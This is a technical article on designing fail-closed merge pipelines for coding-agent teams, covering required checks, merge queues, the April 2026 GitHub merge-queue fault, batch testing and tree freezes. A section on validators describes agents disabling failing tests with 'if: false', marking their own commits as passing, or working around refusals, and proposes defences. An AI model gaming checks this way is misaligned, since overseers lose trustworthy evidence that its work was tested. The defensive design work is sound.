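On GitHub, a team can mark a check as *required*, which blocks a merge until that check passes. Other checks don't block merges. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a required check must pass on the latest commit, and a result of "success", "skipped" or "neutral" counts as passing.

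| Situation | What GitHub records | Can the change merge? |
|---|---|---|
| The check passes | Success | Yes |
| The check returns a neutral result | Neutral | Yes |
| A filter on file paths, branches or commit messages skips the whole workflow | Pending | No |
| A condition skips one job inside a workflow | Success | Yes |
| GitHub skips a job because a job it depends on has failed | Skipped | Possibly |
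| The required check never reports | Waiting for a status | No |

A *workflow* is a file that tells GitHub which jobs to run and when. Skipping the whole workflow fails closed, so the change can't merge, but skipping a single job inside it fails open, so the change can merge without that job having run.

The dependent job is the most dangerous case. Many teams split their tests into several jobs and add a final one that depends on all the others, so that they have to mark only one check as required. If a test job fails, GitHub skips the final job, and the skip may satisfy the requirement. GitHub recommends adding `always()`, which makes the final job run whatever happened before it. The job then has to inspect the results itself, or it will pass every time:

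```yaml
  admit:
    if: ${{ always() }}
    needs: [build, test, schema]
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - env:
          RESULTS: ${{ join(needs.*.result, ' ') }}
        run: '[ "$RESULTS" = "success success success" ]'
```

A check that only searches the results for the word "failure" would admit a change whose tests were cancelled or skipped.

CircleCI, which runs tests for other teams' repositories, once planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes. According to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, it decided to report nothing for them instead, so that a skip can't bypass a required check.

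The pipeline also has to verify who reported a result, because an agent whose account has permission to set statuses could mark its own commit as passing. GitHub lets a team require that a check come from a specific app. Teams should use that option and withhold permission to set statuses from agents.

### Two passing changes can break the tree

Suppose main defines a function called `parse_date` and calls it in twelve places. Agent A renames the function to `read_date` and corrects all twelve calls. Agent B starts from the same commit and adds a thirteenth call to `parse_date`. Both changes pass their tests and merge without a conflict, but main now calls a function that doesn't exist. In a compiled language the next build fails, but in Python the error appears only when the program reaches that line.

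The risk grows with the number of writers. Mergify, which sells a merge queue, measured 153,000 merges by 160 teams over 90 days and reported in July 2026 that the rate at which merges broke main rose 16-fold with team size. Interactions between changes would produce that pattern, although large teams also differ from small ones in other ways. Mergify also found that AI-assisted pull requests broke main about half as often as others. This is some evidence that agents' changes are not individually worse, but the agents may have had easier tasks.

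One remedy is to require every branch to contain the latest main before it merges. GitHub offers this as a setting, but it would limit the running example to six merges an hour, because each merge makes every other agent's test result out of date. Those agents then have to update their branches and test again.

### The "not rocket science" rule

Graydon Hoare, who designed the Rust programming language, met this problem long before coding agents existed. *Not Rocket Science Rule* (graydon2, 2014), which he published under his user name, describes a project he worked on with Ben Elliston at Cygnus/Red Hat around 2001, whose developers were spread across several time zones. Elliston and some colleagues built a system that maintained a separate repository and rejected any change that broke a test. Customers took their code only from that repository, and engineers could start each day from a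 version known to be good.

Elliston called the idea "not rocket science", and Hoare turned it into a rule: "automatically maintain a repository of code that always passes all the tests". Few projects followed it, which surprised him. Some accepted changes first and tested them afterwards, so they found breakages quickly but didn't prevent them. Others tested each change in isolation and then merged it, which allows the `parse_date` accident.

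For Rust, Hoare wrote a program called bors. His notes in *graydon/bors* describe its cycle:

1. A reviewer approves a pull request.
2. Bors merges the approved commit with the current main branch, and puts the result on a separate test branch. If the two don't merge cleanly, it reports an error.
3. A group of test machines builds and tests that merged commit. If there is no result yet, bors waits.
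4. If the tests pass, bors fast-forwards the main branch to the commit that the machines tested. If someone has moved the main branch in the meantime, the fast-forward fails and bors reports an error.

The last step is a compare-and-swap that puts the tested commit on main instead of making a new merge. Bors also handles crashes well because it keeps little state in memory. It runs about once a minute, rereads the whole state from GitHub and the test machines, takes one step and exits.

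This approach is slow because each change has to wait for the previous change's tests to finish. Hoare concedes that some projects have tests too slow for this and need a smaller set for merging, but he argues that teams spend more time on bugs they find later. Even if he is right, bors would fall behind by 54 changes every hour in the running example.

### How a merge queue works

A *merge queue* applies Hoare's rule to a line of waiting changes. In GitHub's version, which GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes, two pull requests go through it like this:

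1. Pull request 1 passes its own required checks, and someone with write access adds it to the queue.
2. GitHub creates a temporary branch that contains main plus pull request 1, and sends an event called `merge_group` to start the validator.
3. Pull request 2 joins the queue. GitHub creates another temporary branch, with main, pull request 1 and pull request 2.
4. If both branches pass, GitHub merges the second branch into main, which brings in both changes.
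5. If pull request 1 fails, GitHub removes it from the queue, rebuilds the branch for pull request 2 without it, and tests again.

If agents A and B put their changes through this queue, the tests for B's change run on a tree where `parse_date` no longer exists. If those tests exercise B's new call, they fail and main stays intact. GitHub tests the second branch without waiting for the first branch's result. The section on batch testing covers this form of speculation.

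GitHub's merge queue fails closed when a required check reports no result. After a time limit set by the team, GitHub treats the checks as failed and removes the pull request from the queue. The merge also fails if the workflow for a required check lacks the `merge_group` trigger, because the check then never reports.

A fail-closed pipeline should leave the merge queue's "Only merge non-failing pull requests" setting on. With it off, a pull request that failed can still merge as long as the last one in its group passed. GitHub offers this option for teams whose tests fail at random. Although the combined tree passed, a later revert can break main. For example, if pull request 1 breaks a feature and pull request 2 happens to repair it, reverting pull request 2 brings the fault back.

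Some teams also weaken the queue by accident. GitHub applies the same list of required checks to a pull request and to its temporary branch in the queue. In *Pull Request Merge Queue Public Beta Feedback*, a GitHub discussion, one user describes getting around this with a "fake build" that always succeeds on the pull request, while the real tests run in the queue. This is safe only if the queue never accepts the pull request's result in place of its own. In another discussion, *Merge queue checks workflows that were triggerd in pull request*, a user reports that the queue did this and that untested changes merged as a result. The report is unconfirmed, but a team can avoid the risk by running a short real test on the pull request instead of a fake one.

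### Who may change the validators

An agent with a failing test can repair the code, edit the test, or edit the workflow file that runs the test. For ordinary pull requests, GitHub runs the version of the workflow in the pull request, so a change that adds `if: false` to the test job makes GitHub skip the job and record a success. An agent may do this without intending harm, because it concluded that the test was unreliable and that disabling it was part of the task.

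A ban on editing tests would be too strict, since a new feature needs new tests and a deliberate change in behavior makes some old ones wrong. The pipeline should treat different files differently:

- **Workflow files, test settings and schemas.** Agents shouldn't change these without a person's approval. A push ruleset can block such changes outright. A team can also keep the workflows in a separate repository to which agents can't write, and require them through a ruleset for the whole organization.
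- **Existing tests.** The validator should run the tests from main on the new code, as well as the agent's edited versions. If the old tests fail and the new ones pass, the agent has changed what counts as correct, and a person should decide whether that was the intention.
- **New tests.** Agents can add these freely. The validator should still record how many tests it ran and refuse the change if the number drops, because a suite that finds no tests may report success.

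A change to a validator should go in its own pull request, and a person should approve it before any code that depends on it merges.

An approval, like a test result, can go out of date. An agent might receive approval for one version of a workflow file and then push another. GitHub has an option that requires approval from someone other than the last person to push, which closes this gap if the agent pushes under its own account.

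### The merge queue fault of April 23, 2026

For several hours, GitHub's merge queue undid work that had already merged while reporting success, a failure that none of these precautions address.

The fault affected *squash merges*, which combine all the commits of a pull request into one, but only when the queue handled two or more pull requests as a group. It came from the way Git does a *three-way merge*. Git compares two versions of a file with a third, the *merge base*, which is normally their latest common ancestor, and treats every difference from it as a deliberate edit.

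Suppose an agent's branch and a colleague's fix both start from commit X, and the fix has already merged. With X as the base, Git treats the fix and the agent's feature as additions and keeps both. If the software wrongly uses the current main as the base, the agent's branch appears to have deleted the fix, and Git removes it without reporting a conflict.

GitHub had written new code for calculating the merge base as part of an unreleased feature. According to the root cause analysis quoted in The Stack, GitHub meant to keep this code behind a *feature flag*, a switch that turns unfinished code off, but the flag didn't cover every case. GitHub's tests had mostly used groups with a single pull request, according to the same analysis, quoted in Oleg's *GitHub Merge Queue Incident*.

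The table combines times from GitHub's public log of the incident, *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), with two from Failure Modes' case study, *The Silent Merge Queue Corruption That Hit 658 GitHub Repos*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05 | GitHub finishes deploying the faulty code |
| 19:38 | GitHub learns of the fault from a rise in support requests |
| 19:50 | GitHub opens a public incident |
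| 19:58 | GitHub announces that it has found the cause and is reverting the change |
| 20:43 | The reverted code is in place on the main service |
| 21:18 | GitHub reports that a separate version for customers with data residency still has the fault |
| 21:43 | GitHub closes the incident |

GitHub took 3 hours and 33 minutes to detect the problem because its monitoring measured whether the service was available, and the service was available throughout. At the running example's rate, an agent team could have merged about 213 changes in that time, many of them on top of damaged code.

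GitHub's final count was 658 repositories and 2,092 pull requests. The Stack reported 2,092 affected projects, but that is the number of pull requests, and Oleg gives 230 repositories. GitHub's chief operating officer first gave a figure of 2,804 pull requests, about 0.07% of the day's merges. GitHub later said its early estimates were deliberately high. The early log also listed rebase merges as affected, but GitHub later ruled them out.

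The small percentage understates the damage because most merges that day couldn't have triggered the fault, and a single bad merge could remove many people's work. Trunk's *What Happens If a Merge Queue Builds on the Wrong Commit* describes a pull request that added 29 lines and removed 34 in review, but landed as a commit that added 245 and removed 1,137.

No commits disappeared from Git, but GitHub couldn't safely repair every repository automatically. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter, that customers had to revert the bad squash commits and reapply the lost changes one by one.

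### Comparing what landed with what was tested and reviewed

The fast-forward rule couldn't catch this fault, because each bad commit sat on top of the existing history. Rerunning the tests on main wouldn't have been reliable either, because a merge that removes a colleague's feature usually removes that feature's tests too, and the remaining tests can all pass.

Two simple comparisons would have done better. A *tree check* compares all the files on main after the merge with the files the validator tested. A *diff check* compares the merge's edits to main with the edits people reviewed.

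The published accounts disagree about where GitHub's software went wrong, so it is unclear whether the tree check would have caught the fault. Failure Modes suggests that the queue tested the correct files and then wrote different ones to main. Trunk claims that the queue built its temporary branch from the wrong commit, so the tests ran on the same wrong files that later landed. Trunk sells a competing merge queue, and its account goes further than GitHub's own, but a queue could fail this way even if that is not what happened on April 23.

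In the table below, X is the original code, F is a colleague's merged fix, N is the agent's new feature and G is another change that arrives late.

| Case | Files tested | Files on main afterwards | Tree check | Diff check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal merge | X, F, N | X, F, N | Passes | Passes |
| The queue tests the right files and writes others | X, F, N | X, N | Fails | Fails |
| The queue tests and writes the same wrong files | X, N | X, N | Passes | Fails |
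| G lands after the test, and the queue merges N without testing again | X, F, N | X, F, G, N | Fails | Passes |

A pipeline needs both checks. The diff check catches the fault under either account of April 23, but it would miss the last case, a repeat of the `parse_date` accident.

Bors and Trunk build their queues differently because of the same two risks. Bors moves main to the exact commit it tested, so nothing untested can land, but an error in building that commit goes straight to main. Trunk uses its temporary branches only for testing and then merges as a person would, so an error in a temporary branch can't reach main, but the merged result could differ from the one that passed. Running both checks makes the choice less important.

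This script performs them for one squash merge. It needs a recent version of Git and a record of the commit that the validator passed.

```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
# after-merge TESTED LANDED REVIEWED
# TESTED: the commit that the validator passed for this pull request
# LANDED: the squash commit on main
# REVIEWED: the last commit of the approved pull request
set -o pipefail
stop() { echo "STOP THE QUEUE: $1" >&2; exit 1; }
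[ $# -eq 3 ] || stop "expected three commits"
tested=$1 landed=$2 reviewed=$3

# Tree check: the hashes match only if all the files match.
a=$(git rev-parse --verify "$tested^{tree}") &&
b=$(git rev-parse --verify "$landed^{tree}") || stop "could not read the trees"
[ "$a" = "$b" ] || stop "main differs from what the validator tested"

# Diff check: hash the added and removed lines, ignoring line numbers.
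edits() {
  git diff-tree -p -U0 --full-index --no-renames "$1" "$2" |
    git patch-id --verbatim | cut -d' ' -f1
}
base=$(git merge-base "$landed^" "$reviewed") &&
a=$(edits "$base" "$reviewed") &&
b=$(edits "$landed^" "$landed") || stop "could not compare the edits"
[ -n "$a" ] && [ "$a" = "$b" ] || stop "main did not get the reviewed edits"
```

The last line also rejects an empty result. Without that condition, two failed comparisons could both return nothing and count as a match.

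The diff check will sometimes raise a false alarm. If two agents correct the same spelling mistake, the later merge contains one fewer edit than its reviewers saw. A person can dismiss such an alarm in a minute, but the queue should stop until someone has checked it.

GitHub's merge queue writes to main itself, so customers can run the tree check only after the merge. They can also run the diff check before the merge, as a required check on the queue's temporary branch. If Trunk's account is correct, running it there would have blocked the bad merges before they changed main.

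## Testing changes in batches and isolating the suspect ones

The validator in the running example can admit only six of the 60 changes that arrive each hour if it tests them one at a time. The gap is wider at a large company. Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Keeping Master Green at Scale* that with 1,000 changes a day and 30 minutes of tests for each, the last change in line would wait more than 20 days.

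A pipeline can combine several changes into a *batch* and run the validator once on the combined code. If the run passes, all the changes merge. If it fails, at least one change is faulty or two of them are incompatible, but the failure alone doesn't show which. A fail-closed pipeline merges nothing from the batch until it has located the fault, so the good changes have to wait too.

### How large a batch should be

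The mathematics of batch testing comes from a wartime blood test. The US authorities were screening every draftee for syphilis, and Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed testing a mixture of several men's samples. A negative result would clear the whole group, and after a positive one the laboratory would test each man's sample separately.

For code, let p be the chance that a change is faulty and n the number of changes in a batch. If faults are independent, the whole batch passes with probability (1 − p)^n. The first run costs 1/n of a run per change. If the batch fails, the pipeline tests every member alone, which adds one run per change. On average:

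runs per change = 1/n + 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 8, a batch passes 85.1% of the time, and testing takes an average of 0.125 + 0.149, or about 0.27, runs per change. Each run occupies a test machine, or *runner*, for 10 minutes. Testing 60 changes an hour would take 10 runners if each change were tested separately, but only 2.7 in batches of eight. The batch sizes below are the best in Dorfman's table for each fault rate, and the other columns are calculated from the formula.

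| Faulty changes | Best batch size | Batches that fail | Runs per change | Runners busy at 60 changes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 10% | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 8 | 15% | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 5 | 23% | 0.43 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 4 | 34% | 0.59 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 3 | 49% | 0.82 | 8.2 |
| 30% | 3 | 66% | 0.99 | 9.9 |

Above a fault rate of about 31%, no batch size saves anything. A team also needs more runners than the last column shows, because a queue grows quickly when the runners are never idle.

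Dorfman's blood tests only had to identify the infected men, but a pipeline also has to put the seven good changes on main together, and it has never tested that combination. Testing it takes one fresh run per failed batch, which raises the average at p = 2% from 0.27 to 0.29 runs per change. About eight good changes an hour end up in a batch that fails, and each waits at least another 20 minutes for the separate tests and then the fresh run.

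A free runner can take all the waiting changes instead of a fixed number, so batches grow only when the load does. *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (2023) tested several batching methods on data from Ericsson and Chrome. In the Chrome data, the average batch shrank from about 95 to 1.5 as the number of machines rose from 1 to 375.

### The fault rate of agents' changes

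The formula needs a value for p, but published rejection rates for agents can overstate it, because projects also reject fixes for reasons other than faults. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects rejected 46.41% of the fixes proposed by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. The reasons included low priority and sessions in which the agent produced no code. Batching would be pointless if all the rejected fixes had been faulty.

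According to *VeeReview* (2026), failed automatic tests and builds accounted for 6.9% of the rejections in the same study. That is about 3% of all the proposed fixes. The true share of faulty fixes must be higher, since reviewers also rejected fixes that were incomplete or took the wrong approach. But most changes that reach a batch in this pipeline have already passed tests on their own branch, which lowers p.

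A team should therefore count its own failures by type of task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of more than 33,000 pull requests from five agents, found that projects accepted documentation and build changes most often, and bug fixes and performance work least often. If fault rates follow the same pattern, documentation changes can go into large batches and bug fixes into small ones.

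### Searching a failed batch

Testing every change alone is quick if enough runners are free, but it uses many runs. *Bisection* uses fewer by halving the number of suspects each time, so it can find a single faulty change among eight in three runs. Suppose the pipeline builds the batch as a chain of eight commits on top of main, one per change, so that the fourth commit contains changes 1 to 4. The validator tests that commit. If it passes, the first four changes can merge immediately, because the validator has tested exactly the commit that will land, and the search continues among the last four. If it fails, the search continues among the first four.

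A pipeline can also test all eight commits in the chain in parallel, without a joint run first. If change 5 is faulty, the first four commits pass and the fifth fails. This is called *speculative testing* because each run assumes that the changes ahead of it will pass. The most compute-intensive version also tests every case in which some of those changes fail.

| Method, for eight changes of which one is faulty | Runs | Time until the other seven can merge |
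|---|---|---|
| One joint run, then each change alone | 1 + 8, and 1 fresh run | 30 minutes, with eight runners |
| One joint run, then bisection | 1 + 3, and usually 1 fresh run | Up to 50 minutes, with one runner |
| All eight commits in the chain at once | 8, and a new run for each change behind the fault | Up to 20 minutes, with eight runners |
| Every possible combination at once | 255 | 10 minutes, with 255 runners |

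In the running example, bisection needs about 0.2 runs per change, which keeps two runners busy. Testing the whole chain at once would take about 11 runners. Bisection is the better default when runners are scarce, and its slowness matters less if the pipeline sets the suspect batch aside.

When a batch contains two faulty changes, bisection finds one of them, the fresh run fails because of the other, and the pipeline searches again. At p = 2%, this happens in about 7% of failed batches of eight.

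Git can automate the search with `git bisect run`, which reads the validator's exit code. Zero means the commit is good, 125 means it can't be tested, and any other code up to 127 means it is bad. Many programs exit with 1 when they crash, so an outage during the search can make Git mark a good commit as bad. The script that runs the validator should therefore exit with 1 only for a real test failure. It should exit with 125 if it can't build the commit, and with a code above 127, which stops the search, if the validator itself is broken.

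### Starting with the likeliest suspect

Splitting a batch into equal halves is efficient only if every change is equally likely to be at fault. *BISCEPTER* (2026) proposes splitting by probability, so that each run has about an even chance of passing. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) tested a similar method on 23 failed batches at SAP, a software company where a single search step can take hours. The batches averaged 18.48 commits. Weighted bisection needed fewer steps than equal halving in 18 cases and more in three. The ranking used to weight the commits put the one that caused the failure first in 43% of cases and in the top five in 87%.

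The simplest use of this idea is to put the riskiest change at the end of the chain. Suppose seven changes each have a 2% chance of being faulty, and an eighth, from an agent with a poor record, has a 20% chance. If the batch fails because of a single fault, there is about a 64% chance that the risky change caused it. The validator then tests the first seven together. If they pass, the fault is in the risky change, and the other seven can merge after that one run.

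*Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski, 2026) used predicted risk to form the batches as well. A language model scored Firefox commits for risk, and high-risk commits went into earlier, smaller batches. In a simulation, this cut test runs by 32.4% and the maximum time to find a culprit by 26.2%, while the average time stayed about the same.

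The predictor was weak. It ranked a faulty commit above a clean one about 69% of the time, and its final test data contained only 15 faulty commits among 2,847. The simulation also concerned slowdowns found after changes had been merged, so the percentages may not apply to a merge queue. The result still suggests that even a rough risk score is useful for ordering tests, but the score shouldn't determine whether a change is merged.

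### Zuul and SubmitQueue

Zuul, an open-source system that tests and merges changes, tests a chain of changes in parallel, each on top of the ones before it. *Project Gating*, part of OpenStack's documentation, describes five changes, A to E, of which A and B pass while C, D and E fail. Zuul merges A and B and drops C. Because the runs for D and E included C, C may have caused their failures, so Zuul tests D again on the updated main branch, and E on top of D.

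Each failure therefore discards the runs behind it. To limit the waste, Zuul tests only the changes in a *window* at the head of the queue. The window starts at 20 changes, grows by one with each merge and halves with each failure.

More machines can't fully solve this problem. Even with unlimited runners, each 10-minute round settles only the changes up to and including the first faulty one, an average of 1/p changes. At p = 2%, that gives at most 300 changes an hour. At p = 10% it gives 60, exactly what the 20 agents submit, so any bad luck creates a backlog that never clears. When Ananthanarayanan's team replayed changes to Uber's iPhone apps through a system like Zuul, throughput stayed the same however many machines they added.

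Uber's own system, SubmitQueue, also prepares for failures. Suppose changes 1, 2 and 3 are waiting. Change 1 has one possible run. Change 2 has two, one on top of change 1 in case change 1 passes and one without it in case it fails. Change 3 has four, because either, both or neither of the earlier changes might land on main. Only three of these seven runs will be needed, one for each change. For n changes there are 2^n − 1 possible runs, of which n are needed, so ten changes have 1,023 possible runs. SubmitQueue estimates how likely each run is to be needed and starts with the most likely.

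SubmitQueue also looks for changes that can't affect each other. The build system divides the code into *targets*, units such as a library or an app, and records which depend on which. If two changes affect no common target, SubmitQueue can test and land them separately.

In the replay with 500 changes an hour and 500 machines, SubmitQueue's median time to a decision was 1.26 times that of a perfect predictor. The median was 8.8 times as long for the Zuul-like system and 9.0 times as long for a system that treated every possible outcome as equally likely. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues evaluated their own company's system on code whose parts are heavily connected, which hurts the simpler methods most.

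Uber later let a small change overtake a slow one. If change B passes both with and without change A, B can land without waiting for A. Uber's *Bypassing Large Diffs in SubmitQueue* proves that this is safe if builds and tests always give the same result for the same input. The 95th-percentile wait fell by 74% between April and June 2023. But the number of runs B needs doubles with every conflicting change ahead of it.

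The speculation used a lot of computing, and *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that SubmitQueue aborted an estimated 40–65% of its runs early. In July 2024 Uber stopped starting runs that were unlikely to be needed and gave priority to those that could let a small change move ahead in the queue. Runs per change fell from 3.39 to 1.85 for its Go code and from 5.43 to 1.96 for Android, and waits also became shorter. These figures compare the weeks before and after, so other changes at Uber may have contributed.

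Even the improved figures are several times the 0.2 to 0.3 runs per change that a simple batch needs at p = 2%, though each of Uber's changes gets its own verdict. Juloori and colleagues list batching as future work. A team with 60 changes an hour has little reason to copy SubmitQueue, because at p = 2% the run that assumes the previous change passes is the right one 98% of the time, which leaves little to predict. *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (2025) adds that adopting Uber's approach could mean rebuilding a company's whole test infrastructure.

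### Flaky tests

A *flaky test* can pass and fail on the same version of a program. Dorfman noted that his formula leaves out test errors. Santos, Pestana and Martins later added false positives and false negatives to the formula in *Extensions of Dorfman's Theory*.

Rare random failures add up in a large test suite. If each of 1,000 tests fails at random once in 20,000 runs, about 5% of full runs will fail even when the code is correct. The share of eight-change batches that fail then rises from 15% to 19%, and more than a fifth of the failing batches contain no faulty change.

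Flaky tests do even more harm during the search for the bad change. When the pipeline retests each of eight changes alone, the chance that at least one of the seven good ones fails at random is 30%. In bisection, one random failure sends the search to the wrong part of the batch. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a review of the research, notes that ordinary bisection fails when tests are flaky.

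Many teams rerun a failed test and accept any pass. This rule fails open because it can let intermittent faults through. If a new fault makes a test fail in 30% of runs, the test has a 70% chance of passing on a single run, but a 97% chance of passing at least once in three. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) notes that most flaky tests are false alarms, but some come from real, sporadic bugs that can later cause failures in production.

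A better rule is to run the failing test ten times on the failed commit and ten times on the version of main beneath it:

- If the test also fails on main, the problem is older than the batch. A person decides whether to repair the test or suspend it until a fixed date.
- If it fails again only on the batch, the pipeline treats the fault as real and searches for it with repeated runs at each step.
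- If it never fails again, the cause is still unknown. A fault that appears in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of staying hidden through ten. The pipeline should require a complete fresh pass before it merges the batch, and record the failure against the test and every change in the batch, so that a repeat stands out.

### Faults that appear only when changes meet

The formula also assumes that changes fail independently, but changes that pass alone can fail together. If a batch contains both changes from the `parse_date` example, the rename and the new call to the old name, the batch fails even though every change in it passes when the validator tests it alone. If the pipeline treats the batch failure as a flaky test and merges all eight changes, it will break main.

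Bisection can also miss a clash between two agents' changes if it tests the halves of a batch separately, because the changes may be in different halves. Testing along the chain avoids this. The first commit to fail adds the second of the clashing changes, and the rest of the batch can pass without it. The report to the agent should name the commit its change failed on, since the agent will find nothing wrong with the change on its own branch.

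Larger batches contain many more possible clashes. Eight changes form 28 pairs, and 16 form 120. If each change has a 2% chance of failing on its own, a batch of eight fails 15% of the time. If each pair also has a 0.5% chance of clashing, the failure rate rises to 26%. At Uber, a change that passed alone had a 5% chance of a clash when one other change to the same part of the code was pending, and a 40% chance when 15 others were.

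Agents that work without knowing about each other may clash more often. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) merged the parallel work of two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and tested the result on two sets of tasks. Ordinary Git merges passed 14% and 54% of the time when neither agent was aware of the other, and 50% and 80% of the time in the condition with the best communication. Many of the remaining failures could be mistakes that one agent would have made alone, so the improvement indicates the number of clashes better than the failure rate does.

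The pipeline can reduce clashes by batching changes to unrelated parts of the code together and putting changes to the same part in separate batches. The later batch then starts from a main branch that already contains the earlier change.

### Changes that depend on a suspect

Agents often build on work that hasn't merged yet. If change 3 adds a function and changes 5 and 6 call it, removing change 3 makes the other two fail. A pipeline that removes only change 3 must then search the batch again, and may attribute the failures to agents whose code is correct.

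Zuul lets an author declare that one change depends on another by writing "Depends-On" and the other change's URL in the commit message or pull request. If a change fails its tests, Zuul removes its declared dependants too. Agents forget to declare dependencies, so the pipeline should also check whether a waiting branch contains the suspect commit in its history, using `git merge-base --is-ancestor`. This check misses copied code and rebased commits, which have new hashes, so the fresh test run without the suspect has to catch those.

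### The quarantine procedure

A search by bisection can take half an hour, and in that time the running example produces 30 more changes. The pipeline therefore has to take the suspect batch out of the queue and let later batches proceed on a main that doesn't include it. The quarantine then works as follows:

1. **Move the batch.** The pipeline creates a branch such as `quarantine/0412` at the exact commit that failed, and the server blocks agents from writing to it. The branch stays on the version of main that the failed run used, so that the test runs of the search differ only in the changes they contain.
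2. **Record where each change came from.** The pipeline writes this record itself and stores it where agents can't edit it.
3. **Hold the dependants.** Changes that rely on any member of the batch stay out of the queue. The agents' claims remain in force, with an expiry time, so that nobody starts the same work again.
4. **Confirm and locate the fault.** The pipeline repeats the failing test to rule out a flaky one, then searches along the chain.
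5. **Release the rest.** The pipeline applies the remaining changes to the current main and runs the full validator on the result, because main has moved.
6. **Return the faulty change.** The agent gets the test report and the commit it failed on. Its dependants wait for the repaired version or go back to their agents too.

If the search hasn't finished after an hour, the pipeline alerts a person and the batch stays where it is. The running example produces about 1.1 suspect batches an hour. At four runs each, they take 45 minutes of machine time per hour, so one runner reserved for quarantine is just enough.

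The record should answer the questions that come up after a fault:

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Agent account and session | Finding the agent's log and its other changes |
| Model, version and settings | Seeing whether faults began with an update |
| Standing instructions and task prompt, stored separately | Finding other agents with the same wrong instruction |
| Base commit | Seeing how old the code was that the agent worked from |
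| Final commit and validator version | Repeating the test |
| Dependencies, declared and detected | Deciding what else to hold |

Standing instructions need their own entry in the shared record because task prompts differ every time. A search for identical prompts would miss ten agents that share one bad instruction file. Prompts can contain confidential material, so the record can hold a checksum while the text stays in restricted storage.

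The base commit is worth recording because changes based on old code are risky. At Uber, changes based on a version of main that was one to ten hours old had a 10–20% chance of breaking it. The agent and the size of the change are also worth recording, because *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that merge conflicts became more likely as pull requests grew, and that their frequency and severity differed between agents.

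### Holding an agent or a configuration

A faulty change may be a single mistake or the first sign of a wrong instruction or a bad model update. In the second case, every agent with the same configuration may be producing the same fault. Including one change with a 30% chance of being faulty raises the failure rate of an eight-change batch from 15% to 39%, so a single bad configuration can cause other agents' batches to fail.

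The pipeline should hold every unmerged change from an agent's configuration the first time the agent weakens a validator or works around a refusal, because its passing results are no longer good evidence. It should do the same the first time two changes that share an instruction or a new model version fail for the same reason.

Ordinary faults need a higher threshold. In the running example, a rule that holds an agent after two faults in its last ten changes would stop about five agents a day through bad luck alone. A threshold of three faults in the last 20 changes would cause one or two false alarms a day. If an agent's fault rate jumped to 30%, this threshold would still catch it after about ten changes.

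In doubtful cases, the pipeline can take the milder step of testing each of the agent's changes alone instead of in shared batches, so that the agent's faults delay only its own work. This also suits a new model or a rewritten prompt that doesn't have a record yet.

During a hold, agents keep their branches and can continue working, but their changes cannot enter the queue. The hold ends when a person has fixed the cause and several of the waiting changes have passed tests individually. If all 20 agents share the configuration, holding it has almost the same effect as freezing the tree.

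## Freezing the tree and reopening it

Rejecting individual changes protects main only while main works and the pipeline can distinguish good changes from bad ones. When either condition fails, the pipeline has to freeze the tree, temporarily blocking all changes except approved repairs.

If a change gets past the validator and stops main from compiling, a strict merge queue will then refuse every change, because nothing built on top of main compiles. But it returns each failure to the agent that submitted the change, so 20 agents start looking for faults in code that has none. If someone tells the queue to ignore the compile error, that error can mask new faults.

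A freeze is also necessary when main looks fine but nobody can trust the reported results. During GitHub's merge queue fault in April 2026, the queue reported success while it undid people's work, so pipelines had no reported failure to block on.

Mozilla's *Deciding to close a tree*, a guide for the *sheriffs* who look after the Firefox code, has a simple test for all these cases, which is to close the tree if things will get worse while it stays open.

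### Open, repairs only and closed

A tree needs two levels of freeze. In the *repairs only* state, repairs can land because the pipeline can still check them. In the *closed* state, nothing lands, because the pipeline may not be able to check a repair reliably. Mozilla's *Tree Rules/comm-central*, an older set of rules for the email program Thunderbird, makes a similar distinction. The tree closes when the build breaks on several platforms, or when so many tests fail at once that nobody can sort the failures accurately. When a failure persists on one or more platforms, ordinary changes need approval but repairs don't.

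| Transition | Trigger | Scope | Who can make it | Condition for leaving the new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to repairs only | A confirmed failure on main, or too many commits without a test result | The affected tree | The pipeline or any maintainer | The full validator passes on main |
| Open to closed | The validators, the merge software or the status service give wrong answers or none | Every tree that uses the faulty service | The pipeline or any maintainer | The service handles one good and one bad test change correctly |
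| Repairs only to closed | A repair makes main worse, or the validator's verdicts become doubtful | The affected tree, or all trees that share the validator | The pipeline or any maintainer | As in the row above |
| Closed to repairs only | The service has handled both test changes correctly | The trees that closed because of it | The maintainer in charge of the freeze | The full validator passes on main |
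| Repairs only to open | The full validator has passed on the exact commit at the head of main | One tree at a time | The pipeline after an automatic freeze, the maintainer after a manual one | A new trigger |

More people can freeze the tree than can reopen it, because a needless freeze only causes some delay. An agent that suspects main is broken can request a validator run on main, and the result determines whether the tree is frozen.

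A freeze can cover less than a whole repository. Chromium's *LUCI Tree Status Service* lets a team define a tree however it likes, so the team could freeze only the code that a fault affects, provided the server can enforce that boundary.

The server has to check the state itself while it handles a push. These lines go after the branch filter in the earlier `update` hook. `tree-status` is a placeholder for the team's own program.

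```bash
state=$(timeout 5 tree-status main) || refuse "the tree's state is unknown"
case $state in
  open) ;;
  repairs-only)
    grep -qxF "$new" /srv/git/approved-repairs \
      || refuse "only approved repairs can land" ;;
  *) refuse "the tree is closed" ;;
esac
```

The list of repairs contains full commit hashes, so each approval covers one exact commit. If the list is missing or the state is a word the hook doesn't recognize, the hook refuses the push. A push the hook has already approved can still land just after a freeze begins, so the program that sets the state should wait for running pushes to finish, then record the commit that main points to.

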